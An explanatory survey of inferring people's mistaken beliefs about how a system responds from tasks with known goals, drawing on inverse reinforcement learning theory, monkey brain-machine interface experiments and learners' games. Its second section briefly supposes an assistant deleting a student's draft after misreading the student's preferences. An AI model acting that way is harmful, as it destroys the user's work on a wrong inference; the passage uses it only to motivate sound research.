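# Tasks with known goals as a way to estimate a person's mistaken model of how a system responds

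## Why an observer needs tasks with known goals

A calibration task is a task whose goal an observer already knows. The observer uses it to learn how a person thinks a system, such as a cursor, vehicle, game or robot arm, responds to them. Because the observer knows what the person was trying to do, the controls the person used are evidence of what they expected those controls to do. The observer can then use these expectations to interpret the person's behaviour on a target task, a later task whose goal the observer doesn't know. The idea belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Economists have worked on closely related ideas for decades under other names.

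An observer needs tasks with known goals because the same behaviour can be explained by what a person wants or by what they mistakenly believe. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student was probably wrong about how long papers take, but might instead like writing through the night. Both explanations fit what the student did, but they call for very different help. An assistant that believed the student enjoyed the writing might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

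Machines with unfamiliar controls raise the same difficulty. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) describe someone who steers a robot arm badly because the interface is new to them, so the robot infers the wrong goal. They also simulated a traveller on a grid who can stop at a safe nearby square or continue past lava to a more valuable one farther away. Each move has a 30 per cent chance of going in a direction the traveller did not choose. A traveller who underestimates that chance heads for the far square. An observer who assumes the traveller knows the risk must conclude that the traveller values the far square very highly.

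### States, actions and soft-optimal choice

Researchers usually write such problems as a Markov decision process. A state s describes the situation at one moment, such as a cursor's position and speed. An action a is what the person does in that state. The dynamics T(s′ | s, a) give the probability that state s′ follows when the person takes action a in state s. The reward function R(s, a, s′) expresses the goal by giving each outcome a numerical score. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

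When a person is mistaken about how a system responds, the problem involves two sets of dynamics. The person chooses actions using an internal dynamics model, which is the rule they act as if they believed, but the real dynamics determine where they end up.

To get from a reward function to a policy, the observer needs a model of how people choose. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use soft-optimal choice, in which better actions are likelier but mistakes occur:

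π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′), with the sum over all actions a′

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)], with the sum over all next states s′

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), with the sum over all actions a

The last two lines are the soft Bellman equations. Q(s, a) is the long-run value the person expects from an action. It equals the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state they land in, averaged over the states where they think they might land. V(s) is the value of being in a state. It is the logarithm of a sum, which acts as a softened maximum and is close to the largest Q when one action stands out. If one action's Q is 1 higher than another's, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the first, so they make fewer mistakes when rewards are larger.

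Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning sets T to the real dynamics, whereas Reddy and colleagues set it to the person's internal model, and the rest of their method follows from this change. An action that looks foolish under the real dynamics may have the highest Q-value under the person's internal model.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that econometricians assume the person always takes the best action, but has momentary private reasons for liking one option or another that the observer cannot see. Under standard assumptions about those reasons, this account leads to the same formulas for the choice probabilities. Data of this kind therefore cannot show whether the person slipped or had a momentary reason for the choice, so "mistake" below covers both.

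### Why longer observation does not settle the matter

In economics, the simplest example of this ambiguity is a bet. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, imagines a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover within the year. She is indifferent to buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, her indifference means she gives him a 90 per cent chance of recovery. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her when he is well, because they can spend it together, the same indifference means she gives him a 75 per cent chance. Her choices depend only on the product of how likely she thinks each outcome is and how much she values money in it. An observer can therefore assume she holds any belief that gives every outcome some chance, adjust her values to match,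 and still predict all her choices.

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory of subjective probability, conceded that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". Tsakas's remedy is to have the woman bet on something in which she has no stake, such as whether her husband received a drug or a placebo, given how his health turned out. Both this bet and a calibration task replace an assumption about a person's values that is hard to defend with one that is easier to defend.

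Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They use the word planner for the whole procedure, biases included, that turns a person's goals into actions. They proved that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns the policy that the observer saw. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore can't rule out any goal from behaviour alone. This includes the opposite of the true goal, because someone who pursues a goal competently acts exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and chooses actions that work against it.

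More data cannot help, because the observer in the theorem already knows the policy perfectly. A preference for simple explanations does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the simplest accounts of a person include absurd ones, such as that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed script. Observers reject these accounts because of what they already believe about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions and hold that preferences cannot be inferred without them.

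In a world with ten states and four actions, a policy consists of 30 free numbers. By Rawat and Rust's count, an observer would have to infer 431 unknowns from them: 30 rewards, 400 transition probabilities and the discount factor. Most empirical work reduces the number of unknowns by assuming that people's beliefs match the real dynamics, an assumption that economists call rational expectations. It is false for a person who is wrong about how the controls work.

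### Fixing the goal first

Knowing the reward also narrows the gap. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who estimated what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. This was possible because servers can reasonably be assumed to want to win, which fixes the reward at 1 for a won game and 0 otherwise. The study also had to restrict the form of those beliefs. In the ten-state world, a known reward and discount factor would still leave 400 transition probabilities to estimate from 30 observed numbers, so a single known goal is rarely enough by itself.

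With calibration tasks the inference runs in two stages:

1. Hold R fixed at the known goal of each calibration task, and find the dynamics T under which the person's actions on those tasks are most probable.
2. Hold T fixed at the result, and find the reward function R under which the person's actions on the target task are most probable.

Reddy and colleagues carry out the first stage with an algorithm they call inverse soft Q-learning, which fits only the person's model of the dynamics. Shah and colleagues follow the same order but fit the person's entire planner.

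In a simulated grid world, Reddy and colleagues compared their two-stage procedure, which first estimates a person's beliefs about how the system responds from tasks with known goals, with a variant of an existing method that estimates goals and beliefs together. The joint method beat random guessing but did far worse than the two-stage procedure. Their algorithm can in principle run without known goals, but they found that this usually made the person's beliefs too difficult to learn correctly.

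None of this refutes Armstrong and Mindermann. A planner that is sensible on every calibration task and perverse on the target task fits the calibration data perfectly. The procedure excludes such a planner by assuming that planners choose soft-optimally under some dynamics and that only the dynamics can vary.

An observer who skips the first stage and uses the real dynamics can be misled even when the person's model is only slightly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, for the standard models of behaviour, including soft-optimal choice, any error in the assumed dynamics, however small, removes the guarantee that the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one. This happens because a reward can depend on where an action leads. Suppose a person thinks that an action leads to A or B with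 equal chance. A reward of 1 for A and 0 for B has the same expected value as a reward of one half for each, so the person behaves identically under both. If the action actually always leads to A, its expected reward is 1 under the first and one half under the second.

Hong and colleagues come to a milder conclusion by asking for less. They assume that the data single out one reward, and that the person's action probabilities respond to the reward in a regular way (strong log-concavity, with a constant c). The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most

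4 |A| R_max Δ / (c (1 − γ)²)

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest possible reward, and Δ the largest gap between the dynamics that the person believes in and the dynamics that the observer attributes to them. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so the bound is very loose for tasks in which distant consequences matter. But it does fall to zero as the observer's model approaches the person's own, which is a good argument for fitting that model.

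Even if the first stage estimates the person's internal dynamics perfectly, a reward inferred using them may still lead to the wrong actions under the real dynamics, so some of Skalse and Abate's difficulty remains. The risk is smaller when the candidates are a few distinct goals, such as different landing sites, than when the reward could be any function.

### Two buttons

For example, a person moves a cart with two buttons, marked left and right. The buttons work as marked, but the observer assigns a prior probability of 0.2 to the person believing they are reversed. Under either belief, the person presses the button they didn't intend 10 per cent of the time. In the equations above, this is soft-optimal choice in a one-step task where reaching the goal is worth about 2.2 more than missing it.

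The observer tells the person to go right, and the person presses left. Someone who thinks the buttons are reversed does this with probability 0.9, and someone who thinks they work as marked does it with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person thinks the buttons are reversed rises from 0.20 to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 0.69. A second left press raises it to 0.95.

In the target task, the person is equally likely to want to go left or right, and presses left. Someone who wants to go right would press left either because they think the buttons are reversed and press as intended (0.95 × 0.9), or because they think the buttons are normal and slip (0.05 × 0.1). These add up to 0.86. Because the two goals were equally likely, 0.86 is also the probability that a person who pressed left wants to go right. Without calibration, the same calculation gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1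 = 0.26.

| Left presses when told to go right | Probability that the buttons seem reversed | Probability that a later left press means "wants right" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The last column can go no higher than 0.90, because slips remain possible however well the observer knows the person.

More observation of the target task would not have produced this result. Suppose the person keeps to one unknown goal and presses left a hundred times. They would press left nine times in ten if they wanted left and saw the buttons as marked, or if they wanted right and saw them reversed. The odds of the first explanation over the second therefore stay at the initial four to one. The probability that the person wants right is 0.26 after the first press and falls towards 0.20 with further presses.

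### Four premises

The calculation is based on the assumptions that the person adopts the stated goal, acts sensibly given their beliefs, keeps those beliefs unchanged, and applies them in the target task. Breaking these assumptions one at a time gives an idea of how much each contributes.

The calibration assumes that the person pursues the stated goal. Suppose instead there is a 10 per cent chance that the person, for reasons of their own, aims left throughout. Two left presses then raise the probability of reversal to 0.67 instead of 0.95. Even a thousand would raise it only to 0.69, because a contrary person who understands the buttons makes the same presses as an obedient person who misunderstands them. The calibration task then has the same ambiguity as the original task. Whether people pursue the goals that experimenters set them is an empirical question.

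It matters whether the person acts sensibly, because the observer treats every departure from sensible action as evidence of a mistaken belief. If the person slips 40 per cent of the time, two left presses justify only a 0.36 probability of reversal, but an observer who assumes a slip rate of 10 per cent will still arrive at 0.95. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they attribute poor choices mainly to wrong beliefs about the dynamics and set aside biases in planning. They also raise the possibility that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The fitted model would then describe how these people act but not what they believe, which is why the definition of an internal dynamics model includes the words "as if".

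The assumption that a person's beliefs stay fixed is more doubtful, since people learn. Reddy and colleagues defend it for someone who has practised with a system and still finds it unintuitive. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) object that earlier work, including Reddy and colleagues', treats a person's policy as fixed, when in practice the person is likely to be learning while the observer collects data. They studied learners whose average shortfall from the best policy approaches zero over time. They proved that an observer can work out from such a learner which action is best, but has no general guarantee of recovering how much better it is than the others.

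Calibration can itself teach the person how the system responds. A person who presses left and watches the cart go left has evidence that the buttons are not reversed. If there is an even chance that a mistaken person has noticed this before the target task begins, the probability that a left press in that task means the person wants to go right is 0.48, so the observer learns almost nothing about the goal from it.

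An observer who applies a model fitted on one task to another also has to assume that the person plans in the same way in both. Shah and colleagues make this assumption for sufficiently similar environments and call it a strong one. They consider it reasonable for variations on one task, but write that people probably have different biases in different tasks because they use rules of thumb specific to each task. Suppose the target task uses a new panel of buttons, and the person's confusion about the old panel does not help predict how they understand the new one. The correct probability that a left press means "wants right" is then 0.26 again, but the observer still uses 0.86. The calibration data would not reveal the error, because the fitted model describes the old panel as well as before.

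## Monkeys steering a cursor by brain activity toward instructed targets

Fitting someone's internal dynamics model requires knowing what commands they gave, what those commands did, and what they were trying to achieve. This is hard for ordinary movements because researchers can record only a few of the thousands of neurons that drive an arm through dozens of muscles. A brain-machine interface avoids this difficulty by moving a device directly in response to recorded brain activity. Golub, Chase and Yu (2013), in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, used one to estimate how a rhesus monkey expected its brain activity to move a cursor. The estimated expectations differed from the cursor's real dynamics and explained the monkey's commands significantly better than the real dynamics did. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population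 activity during sensorimotor control*, extended the method and applied it to two monkeys.

*Brain–computer interfaces for dissecting cognitive processes underlying sensorimotor control* (Golub, Chase and colleagues, 2016) describes the advantages of such an interface: the experimenter decides which neurons move the cursor, records all of them, and chooses the rule that turns their activity into movement. The experimenter also controls what the monkey sees of the result. It is not yet known whether the brain controls a cursor in this way by the same mechanisms as an arm.

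In the 2015 study, each of two monkeys had 96 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls the arm. The electrodes picked up an average of 26 units in monkey A and 39 in monkey C. A unit is one neuron, or a few neurons that cannot be told apart in the recording. A computer counted each unit's electrical spikes every 33 milliseconds. Each trial began with the cursor in the centre of the screen. One of 16 evenly spaced targets then appeared seven to nine centimetres away, and the monkey had at most two seconds to bring the cursor to it. If the monkey then held the cursor there briefly, it received a sip of water. Both monkeys succeeded on nearly every trial and took less than a second on average. The main analysis used 5,908 trials from monkey A and 4,577 from monkey C.

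Each of these trials is a calibration task in the sense used here. The water reward and the high success rate are good evidence that the monkeys wanted the cursor on the target.

### The real mapping and the monkey's version of it

The real dynamics of the cursor were

x_t = A x_{t−1} + B u_t + b

where x_t is the cursor's position and velocity at time step t, and u_t is the list of spike counts, averaged over the last five time steps to smooth the movement. A determines how the cursor's previous state carries over, B how hard and in which direction each unit pushes the cursor, and b is a constant that offsets the units' resting activity. In the terms of the previous section, x is the state, u is the action, and the equation takes the place of T, with no randomness.

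The experimenters set B anew at the start of each day. They showed the monkey targets, recorded its activity, and used regression to find which activity went with which target direction. Over about 40 trials, they gradually reduced the help they gave the monkey in steering. The monkeys could use the resulting mapping well immediately, but it did not necessarily match what the monkeys expected.

The monkey's internal dynamics model has the same form, with its own parameters:

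x̃_t = Ã x̃_{t−1} + B̃ u_t + b̃

Here x̃_t is the position and velocity that the monkey expects the cursor to have. The activity u_t is the same in both equations. The real mapping is one of the candidates, so the fit could return it if a monkey understood the interface perfectly.

Restricting the candidates to linear models also leaves far fewer unknowns than in the ten-state world of the previous section. With 26 units, the part of B̃ that turns activity into velocity has 52 entries, and monkey A completed about 169 successful trials in a typical session, each with many time steps.

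### Internal model estimation

A monkey cannot steer by seeing where the cursor is now, because vision takes time. Golub and colleagues measured how long after a target appeared the monkey's activity began to turn toward it, and found delays of 100 milliseconds for monkey A and 133 milliseconds for monkey C. Yet the monkeys' commands pointed closest to the target when the researchers drew them from the cursor's current position, and less close when they drew them from the position the monkey had last seen. The monkeys were apparently predicting the cursor's current position.

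Two other experiments support this. Golub, Yu and Chase, in *Internal Models Engaged by Brain-computer Interface Control* (2012), hid the cursor from a monkey until it had left a zone around the centre. After the cursor reappeared, the monkey's activity took about 130 milliseconds to begin correcting its course, but the monkey's commands again suited the cursor's present position better than the position the monkey had last seen. In *Rapid control and feedback rates enhance neuroprosthetic control*, monkeys controlled the cursor better when the interface accepted commands more often, even though they received visual feedback no more often, as one would expect if monkeys act on predictions.

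Internal model estimation, the method Golub and colleagues developed, builds this prediction into the fit:

1. At each time step, start from the cursor's position and velocity as the monkey last saw them.
2. Apply a candidate internal model once for every time step since then, using the brain activity recorded at each. This gives the position and velocity that the monkey would expect now.
3. Compare the expected velocity with a straight line from the expected position to the target.
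4. Adjust the candidate so that, over all the trials used for fitting, the expected velocities point at the targets as nearly as possible.

The comparison with the target rests on the equation

G = p̃_t + α_t ṽ_t + r_t

where G is the target's position, p̃_t and ṽ_t are the expected position and velocity, and r_t is an error term. The number α_t can take any non-negative value at each time step. The fit therefore assumes that the monkey means to go toward the target, but makes no assumption about how fast.

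Because nobody can observe the monkey's expectations, Golub and colleagues used expectation maximisation. This algorithm estimates the hidden expectations under the current candidate, uses those estimates to improve the candidate, and repeats, in this case for up to 5,000 rounds. In 2013 they estimated the delay along with everything else. In 2015 they fixed it in advance from their measurements. (The paper gives it as three time steps for both monkeys, although 133 milliseconds is four, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.)

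They then tested each fitted model on trials they had left out of the fit. They ran the model forward from the last visible cursor position and the recorded activity, without using the target, to get the direction in which the monkey meant to move, and then checked that direction against the target. This resembles an easy target task, since the monkey always had the same kind of goal and used the same cursor on the same day.

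### How much of the error the mismatch explained

Golub and colleagues measured error as the angle by which the cursor would have missed the target if it had continued in a straight line. A command that would have made the cursor touch the target had no error. At the start of a typical trial, with the target 85 millimetres away, a command could point up to 9.5 degrees off the target's centre without error, so a command 30 degrees off centre had an error of 20.5 degrees.

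On the held-out trials, this error was about 65 per cent smaller when they computed it with the fitted internal models than with the real mapping (70 per cent for monkey A and 59 per cent for monkey C). When they write that mismatch "explained" 65 per cent of movement errors, they mean this reduction in the average angle, not a share of variance, which is the more common meaning of the phrase.

On most trials the cursor went fairly straight to the target, and the two mappings agreed. On the rest it wandered, but under the fitted model the monkey's activity still pointed at the target. An observer who knew only the real mapping might have thought the monkey had lost interest or was aiming somewhere else.

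Users of brain-machine interfaces are known to have trouble controlling the cursor's speed, and the fitted models also accounted for this. According to the models, the monkeys meant the cursor to be stiller than it was while they waited in the centre, and to move faster than it did once the target appeared. Both intentions suit the task, and because the fit assumed nothing about speed, this agreement is better evidence for the models than another check on direction would have been.

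### Cursor movements alone

Golub and colleagues then repeated the fit with cursor velocity in place of brain activity. For this comparison they used a simpler version of the method that ignores how one velocity leads to the next. With brain activity, the simpler version still explained 54 per cent of the errors in monkey A and 46 per cent in monkey C. (These were errors in the unsmoothed commands, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 70 and 59 per cent above.) With cursor velocity alone, it explained none of the errors, since the fitted models' errors were about as large as the cursor's own, or larger.

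An invented example with two units and a cursor that moves only left or right shows why. Suppose the cursor's real velocity is u₁ + u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the units' activity relative to their resting rates and positive velocity is rightward. The monkey acts as if the velocity were 3u₁ − u₂.

| u₁ | u₂ | Real velocity | Velocity the monkey expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
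| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The cursor does the same thing in all three rows, but in the last row the monkey was trying to go left. The expected velocity equals the real velocity plus twice the difference between the two units. That difference has no effect on the cursor, so someone who watches only the cursor can't tell the rows apart.

The fitted models' ability to explain the errors depended on the part of the brain activity that had no effect on the cursor. When Golub and colleagues shuffled that part between time steps, every cursor movement stayed the same, but the models no longer explained the errors.

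When cursor velocity replaces brain activity, the fitted model can do little except rotate and rescale the actual cursor movement. This would help if the cursor always veered to the same side, but in these trials the errors to the left and right roughly cancelled out. The monkeys' mistakes looked like noise in the cursor's movements even though they followed a fixed rule.

This matters for studies that record only a joystick or keyboard. When a two-axis joystick sets a cursor's velocity in two dimensions, each velocity corresponds to one joystick position, so recording the joystick adds nothing to recording the cursor. An observer with such data can find consistent mistakes, such as believing that an axis is reversed or that the cursor is more sensitive than it is. The reversed buttons in the previous section are a mistake of this kind. But if a person's mistaken expectations produce errors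 that look irregular, the observer will attribute them to slips, and the random part of the soft-optimal choice formula will account for them. Failing to find a mistaken model in such data is therefore only weak evidence that the person has a correct one.

Behavioural data are still useful despite this result. *Simplified internal models in human control of complex objects* describes reaching experiments in which a machine pushed on people's arms or the experimenters changed how hand movements appeared on a screen. Participants learned to cancel out the disturbance, and researchers inferred from the movements alone that the participants had acquired a model of it. Those disturbances were consistent, and the experimenters had chosen them. Games can also provide some of the variety that the neurons provided here. If the same key has different effects depending on a vehicle's speed or tilt,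 a person's choices across many situations reveal more about their expectations than steering a simple cursor does.

Golub and colleagues' experiment and joystick studies also set out to estimate different things. In Golub and colleagues' experiment, the command was the monkey's neural activity, and the monkey could be wrong about what each pattern of activity would do. In a joystick study, the command is the joystick's position, and any error between brain and hand happens before the observer records that position.

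### Noise, difficulty or belief

The smaller errors under the fitted models do not alone show that the monkeys had mistaken expectations. A reviewer of the 2015 paper suggested, in comments the journal published, that the monkeys might understand the mapping perfectly but have noisy neurons. If the noise is correlated across neurons, some mappings cancel more of it than others, and the fitted model might simply be one that cancels more.

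To test this, Golub and colleagues simulated monkeys with a correct model. For each of 32 directions, they averaged the recorded activity that had moved the cursor closest to that direction and used the average as the intended command. They then added noise taken from the recordings. In the simulation, errors were larger under the fitted model than under the real mapping, the opposite of what they had found in the monkeys. This answers the objection well, although they drew the noise from all directions together, which assumes that noise is the same whichever direction a monkey intends.

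Another published comment suggested that monkeys may find some patterns of activity hard to produce. An animal that could only push the cursor up, down, left or right would have to zigzag toward a diagonal target even if it knew exactly how the interface worked. Golub and colleagues replied that the monkeys had produced movements in every direction, with neighboring directions typically less than a quarter of a degree apart. This rules out the extreme case but does not show that all directions were equally easy, which is what the reviewer ultimately asked about.

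The reviewers also asked why Golub and colleagues did not conclude that they had set the interface badly and should have used the fitted model as the mapping. Golub and colleagues agreed that using it might improve control, but they had not tried it. Whether the fitted model is called a belief or a better translation of brain activity matters little to an observer who only wants to know where the monkey meant to go, but it does matter to one who wants to predict how the monkey will respond when the interface changes.

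### Altering the mapping

Golub and colleagues examined such a change in 36 experiments with monkey A. After about 169 successful trials with the original mapping, they changed the direction in which some or all of the units pushed the cursor. In 20 of the experiments, they rotated the push of half the units by 60 degrees. In the others, they rotated the push of a quarter of the units by 90 degrees or of all the units by 30 degrees. Each change made the cursor veer to one side. The monkey used the altered mapping for about 365 successful trials, and in 33 of the experiments they then restored the original mapping.

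To track the monkey's expectations, the researchers fitted a new internal model every 16 trials, using the previous 48 trials. The monkey's cursor errors were large after the mapping changed, then gradually fell. As they fell, the fitted model moved toward the altered mapping, and it moved back when the original mapping returned. At every stage, the monkey's activity pointed much closer to the targets under the current fitted model than under the real mapping. The model fitted before the change matched the monkey's activity less and less well, so a fitted model can go out of date within a session.

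The 2012 paper contains a simpler analysis that does not depend on the fitting method. Golub and colleagues assumed that after 160 trials a monkey's expectations would roughly match the original mapping. They then changed the mapping and tested whether the monkey's activity suited the original or the new one better. The original mapping suited it better for the first 48 trials after the change, so the monkey was still steering as if the mapping had not changed. From 80 trials after the change, the new mapping suited it better. The analysis covered 20 experiments in which half the units were rotated by 60 degrees. These are probably the same 20 as in the later paper, which would make this a second analysis of the same data rather than a replication. The timing is consistent with *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, which reports that brains can counteract rotations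 of this kind within tens to hundreds of trials.

When the experimenters changed the cursor, the fitted model changed with it. This is the best evidence that the model reflects something the monkey had learned about the interface, because a fixed translation of brain activity into intentions should have stayed the same. It is less clear what the monkey had learned. As the 2012 paper points out, a monkey is unlikely to know exactly which neurons move the cursor. It might instead have learned to aim to one side of the target. In *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands*, two monkeys learned to move a cursor to remembered targets in virtual reality, and their brain activity already reflected the adapted command while they were planning the movement. Either kind of learning changes what the monkey expects from a given pattern of activity, so the model can be fitted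 without distinguishing them.

More surprisingly, the fitted model stayed nearly constant as the monkey practiced with the original mapping, even though the mismatch between the two was large enough to account for most of the monkey's errors. Golub and colleagues suggest that a monkey that almost always succeeds has little reason to improve. If so, mistaken models may last longest in people who already perform well enough, which would give an observer time to estimate those models.

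### Whether the monkeys aimed straight

Golub and colleagues knew that the monkey wanted to move the cursor to the target, but many routes lead there within two seconds. They also fixed the monkey's policy by requiring the expected velocity to point straight at the target.

They call straight aiming a reasonable first assumption because the cursor, on average, moved straight to the target. They mention alternatives, such as moving as smoothly as possible or minimising error at the end of the movement, but saw no clear evidence that monkeys steer a cursor in these ways. The real cursor's path is somewhat indirect evidence of what the monkey intended, because it also depends on the real mapping.

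The held-out trials test part of the assumption. If the monkeys had often meant to take detours or had stopped trying, their activity on those trials should have pointed away from the target under the fitted model, and mostly it did not. But held-out trials cannot reveal a habit present in every trial. Suppose a monkey always aimed 10 degrees clockwise of the target. The fit would attribute this to a belief that the cursor veers 10 degrees anticlockwise, and the fitted model would then predict the held-out trials perfectly. The same problem arises with the contrary person with two buttons. Such a simple habit is unlikely here. It would have made the cursor veer clockwise on average unless a mistaken belief happened to cancel it out, and before the mapping changed, the cursor veered to neither side on average. A more complicated habit, such as curving one way toward some targets and the other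 way toward others, is harder to rule out.

The assumption about prediction mattered less. Golub and colleagues tried several versions of the model, including one in which the monkey aims from where it last saw the cursor, and all predicted held-out trials about equally well. The version without prediction was inconsistent with itself, because its commands still pointed closest to the target from a more recent cursor position than the one it assumed. But most of the explanatory power came from B̃, the part of the model that describes what each unit does. This is mildly encouraging for Reddy and colleagues' later method, which drops both linear dynamics and the feedback delay.

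## Learners in games: inferred misconceptions checked against what people believed

A monkey can't report what it expects a cursor to do, so Golub and colleagues could check their fitted models only against more brain activity. Researchers who study people can ask them what they believe. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, estimated people's beliefs about a simple game from their actions and compared the estimates with the beliefs they stated. They developed the method further in *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015). Teachers can often tell what a student has misunderstood by watching the student work towards a known goal, and the researchers wanted software that could do the same.

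### Choosing from a list of candidate beliefs

The method starts with a list of candidate dynamics, each one a belief that the learner might hold about what the actions do. The game sets the goal, so the reward function is known. For each candidate T, Rafferty and colleagues compute how someone who believed it would play, and then apply Bayes' rule:

p(T | actions, states) ∝ p(T) × p(a₁ | s₁, T) × … × p(aₙ | sₙ, T)

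The prior p(T) can give extra weight to misconceptions known to be common. Each further term is the probability that a person with that belief would take the observed action. These probabilities come from soft-optimal choice, with each Q(s, a) multiplied by a number β. A larger β means fewer mistakes, and a β of zero means random play. Q differs slightly from Reddy and colleagues' version in that the value of the next state is the average of its Q-values, weighted by the person's own choice probabilities. The person therefore in effect allows for their own future mistakes.

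In an invented example, a student prepares a microbe for one attempt at a game level by buying mitochondria, the parts of a cell that turn food into energy. The microbe can hold up to two. Each costs 0.1, and winning is worth 1. The student may believe that the microbe needs none, one or two, and expects to win with probability 0.9 if it has at least as many as they believe it needs and 0.1 if it does not. The observer gives the three beliefs equal prior probability and sets β to 10.

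For a student who thinks the microbe needs two, the first mitochondrion is useless by itself but makes it possible to buy the second. Buying it is therefore worth about 0.70, against 0.10 for playing immediately. Suppose the student buys two and then plays:

| Student's belief | Chance of buying the first | Chance of buying the second | Probability after one purchase | Probability after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
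| Needs none | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Needs one | 0.999 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Needs two | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The first purchase makes sense under either of the last two beliefs, so we can't use it to tell them apart. The second purchase favours "needs two", but "needs one" still has a probability of 0.20 because an unnecessary mitochondrion is cheap, and under soft-optimal choice players often make mistakes that lose them little.

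### The spaceship experiment

In the experiment that Rafferty and colleagues described in 2012, 25 participants learned to control a spaceship by pressing buttons. Each press moved the ship a fixed distance. The experimenters told participants that each button either usually moved the ship in one particular direction or moved it in a random direction, and left them to find out which. Participants alternated between trying out buttons and planning flights. For each of six flights, they entered a series of presses meant to take the ship from its current location to a specified one. They could also use drop-down menus below the buttons to indicate how they thought each button worked.

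The flight plans served as calibration tasks. In 73 per cent of them (about 110 of 150), the belief that the method rated most probable matched what the participant had stated about the buttons they used. The 2012 paper gives no figure for guessing. If a button could move the ship in any of four directions or at random, a blind guess would be correct one time in 5 for one button and one time in 25 for two, so 73 per cent is probably far better than chance.

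Some of the misses were unavoidable, because a plan can make sense under several beliefs. When a human observer would also have struggled to tell which belief a participant held, the method tended to give similar probabilities to all the beliefs that fitted. This is a good reason to keep the whole distribution instead of only the most probable belief, because an assistant can then wait for more evidence when, for example, two beliefs each have a probability of 0.45.

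The 2015 article *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* reports two laboratory experiments in which the method inferred people's beliefs about as accurately as human observers did. If people can't do better from the same actions, the remaining errors are more likely to come from uninformative actions than from a fault in the method, although people and the method could share a wrong assumption about how learners plan. Rafferty's dissertation, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, therefore also describes how to design more informative games by predicting how much a game will reveal before anyone plays it. In a game about learning concepts, the best designs produced up to twice as much information as an uninformed design.

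### What the stated beliefs add

A separate statement of belief can show whether a person believes the fitted model or only acts as if they do, which their actions alone can't show. In the spaceship experiment, the fitted beliefs mostly agreed with the stated ones, so the fitted model seems close to what people think, at least in a simple environment.

Few other studies have such a record. Reddy and colleagues, for example, note that they don't know their human users' true internal dynamics. They gain confidence in their fitted model because it helped them assist those users, which is less direct evidence.

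The participants' statements aren't a perfect record either. Someone might have set the menus first and then planned the flight from them, which would make the actions agree more closely with the statements. A single menu choice also doesn't show how sure the person was. The bigger limitation is that the experimenters had told participants what kinds of button there were. Anyone who accepted this held a belief on the list, so the experiment tested whether the method could pick the right entry from a complete list.

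### Students playing Microbes

In the educational game Microbes, players guide a microbe through increasingly difficult environments and can equip it with mitochondria and with chloroplasts, which make food from sunlight. Rafferty and colleagues analysed data from 127 students at seven schools on the sixth level, where sunlight first appears. Each candidate belief was the number of mitochondria and the number of chloroplasts a student thought would be best, and nobody could guarantee that the list of candidates was complete. The possible actions were buying either kind of part and attempting the level.

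After playing, the students took a test on cell biology. The inferred beliefs predicted their scores, which were highest among students who were inferred to think a moderate number of each part was ideal. This is what one would expect if the inferences were right, since a microbe on this level needs both parts but wastes resources if it has too many. The evidence is weaker than that from the spaceship experiment, because the test measured general knowledge of the subject and didn't ask students how many chloroplasts they had thought their microbe needed. Students who are good at school might simply play more sensibly and also score better.

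LaMar (2014), in *Models for Understanding Student Thinking using Data from Complex Computerized Science Tasks*, used data from a pilot of the same game to measure students' ability. LaMar assumed that every student understood what the parts did, and estimated a separate β for each student as the measure. The best of these estimates, which used the students' purchases, had a correlation of 0.52 with test scores, compared with 0.38 for the better of two measures based only on wins and losses.

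LaMar also found that the game did not always determine a student's goal. Some students kept playing levels they had already won, and it was unclear whether they wanted to win faster or were just experimenting. Ability estimates agreed better with the test when LaMar excluded what students did on a level after first winning it.

### Misconceptions missing from the list

In the invented case above, suppose a student never finds the screen for buying mitochondria and plays without any. The observer's probability for "needs none" rises to 0.995 after one attempt and higher with more attempts. The probabilities of the listed beliefs must add up to one, so the closest belief on the list gets the probability that should have gone to the missing explanation.

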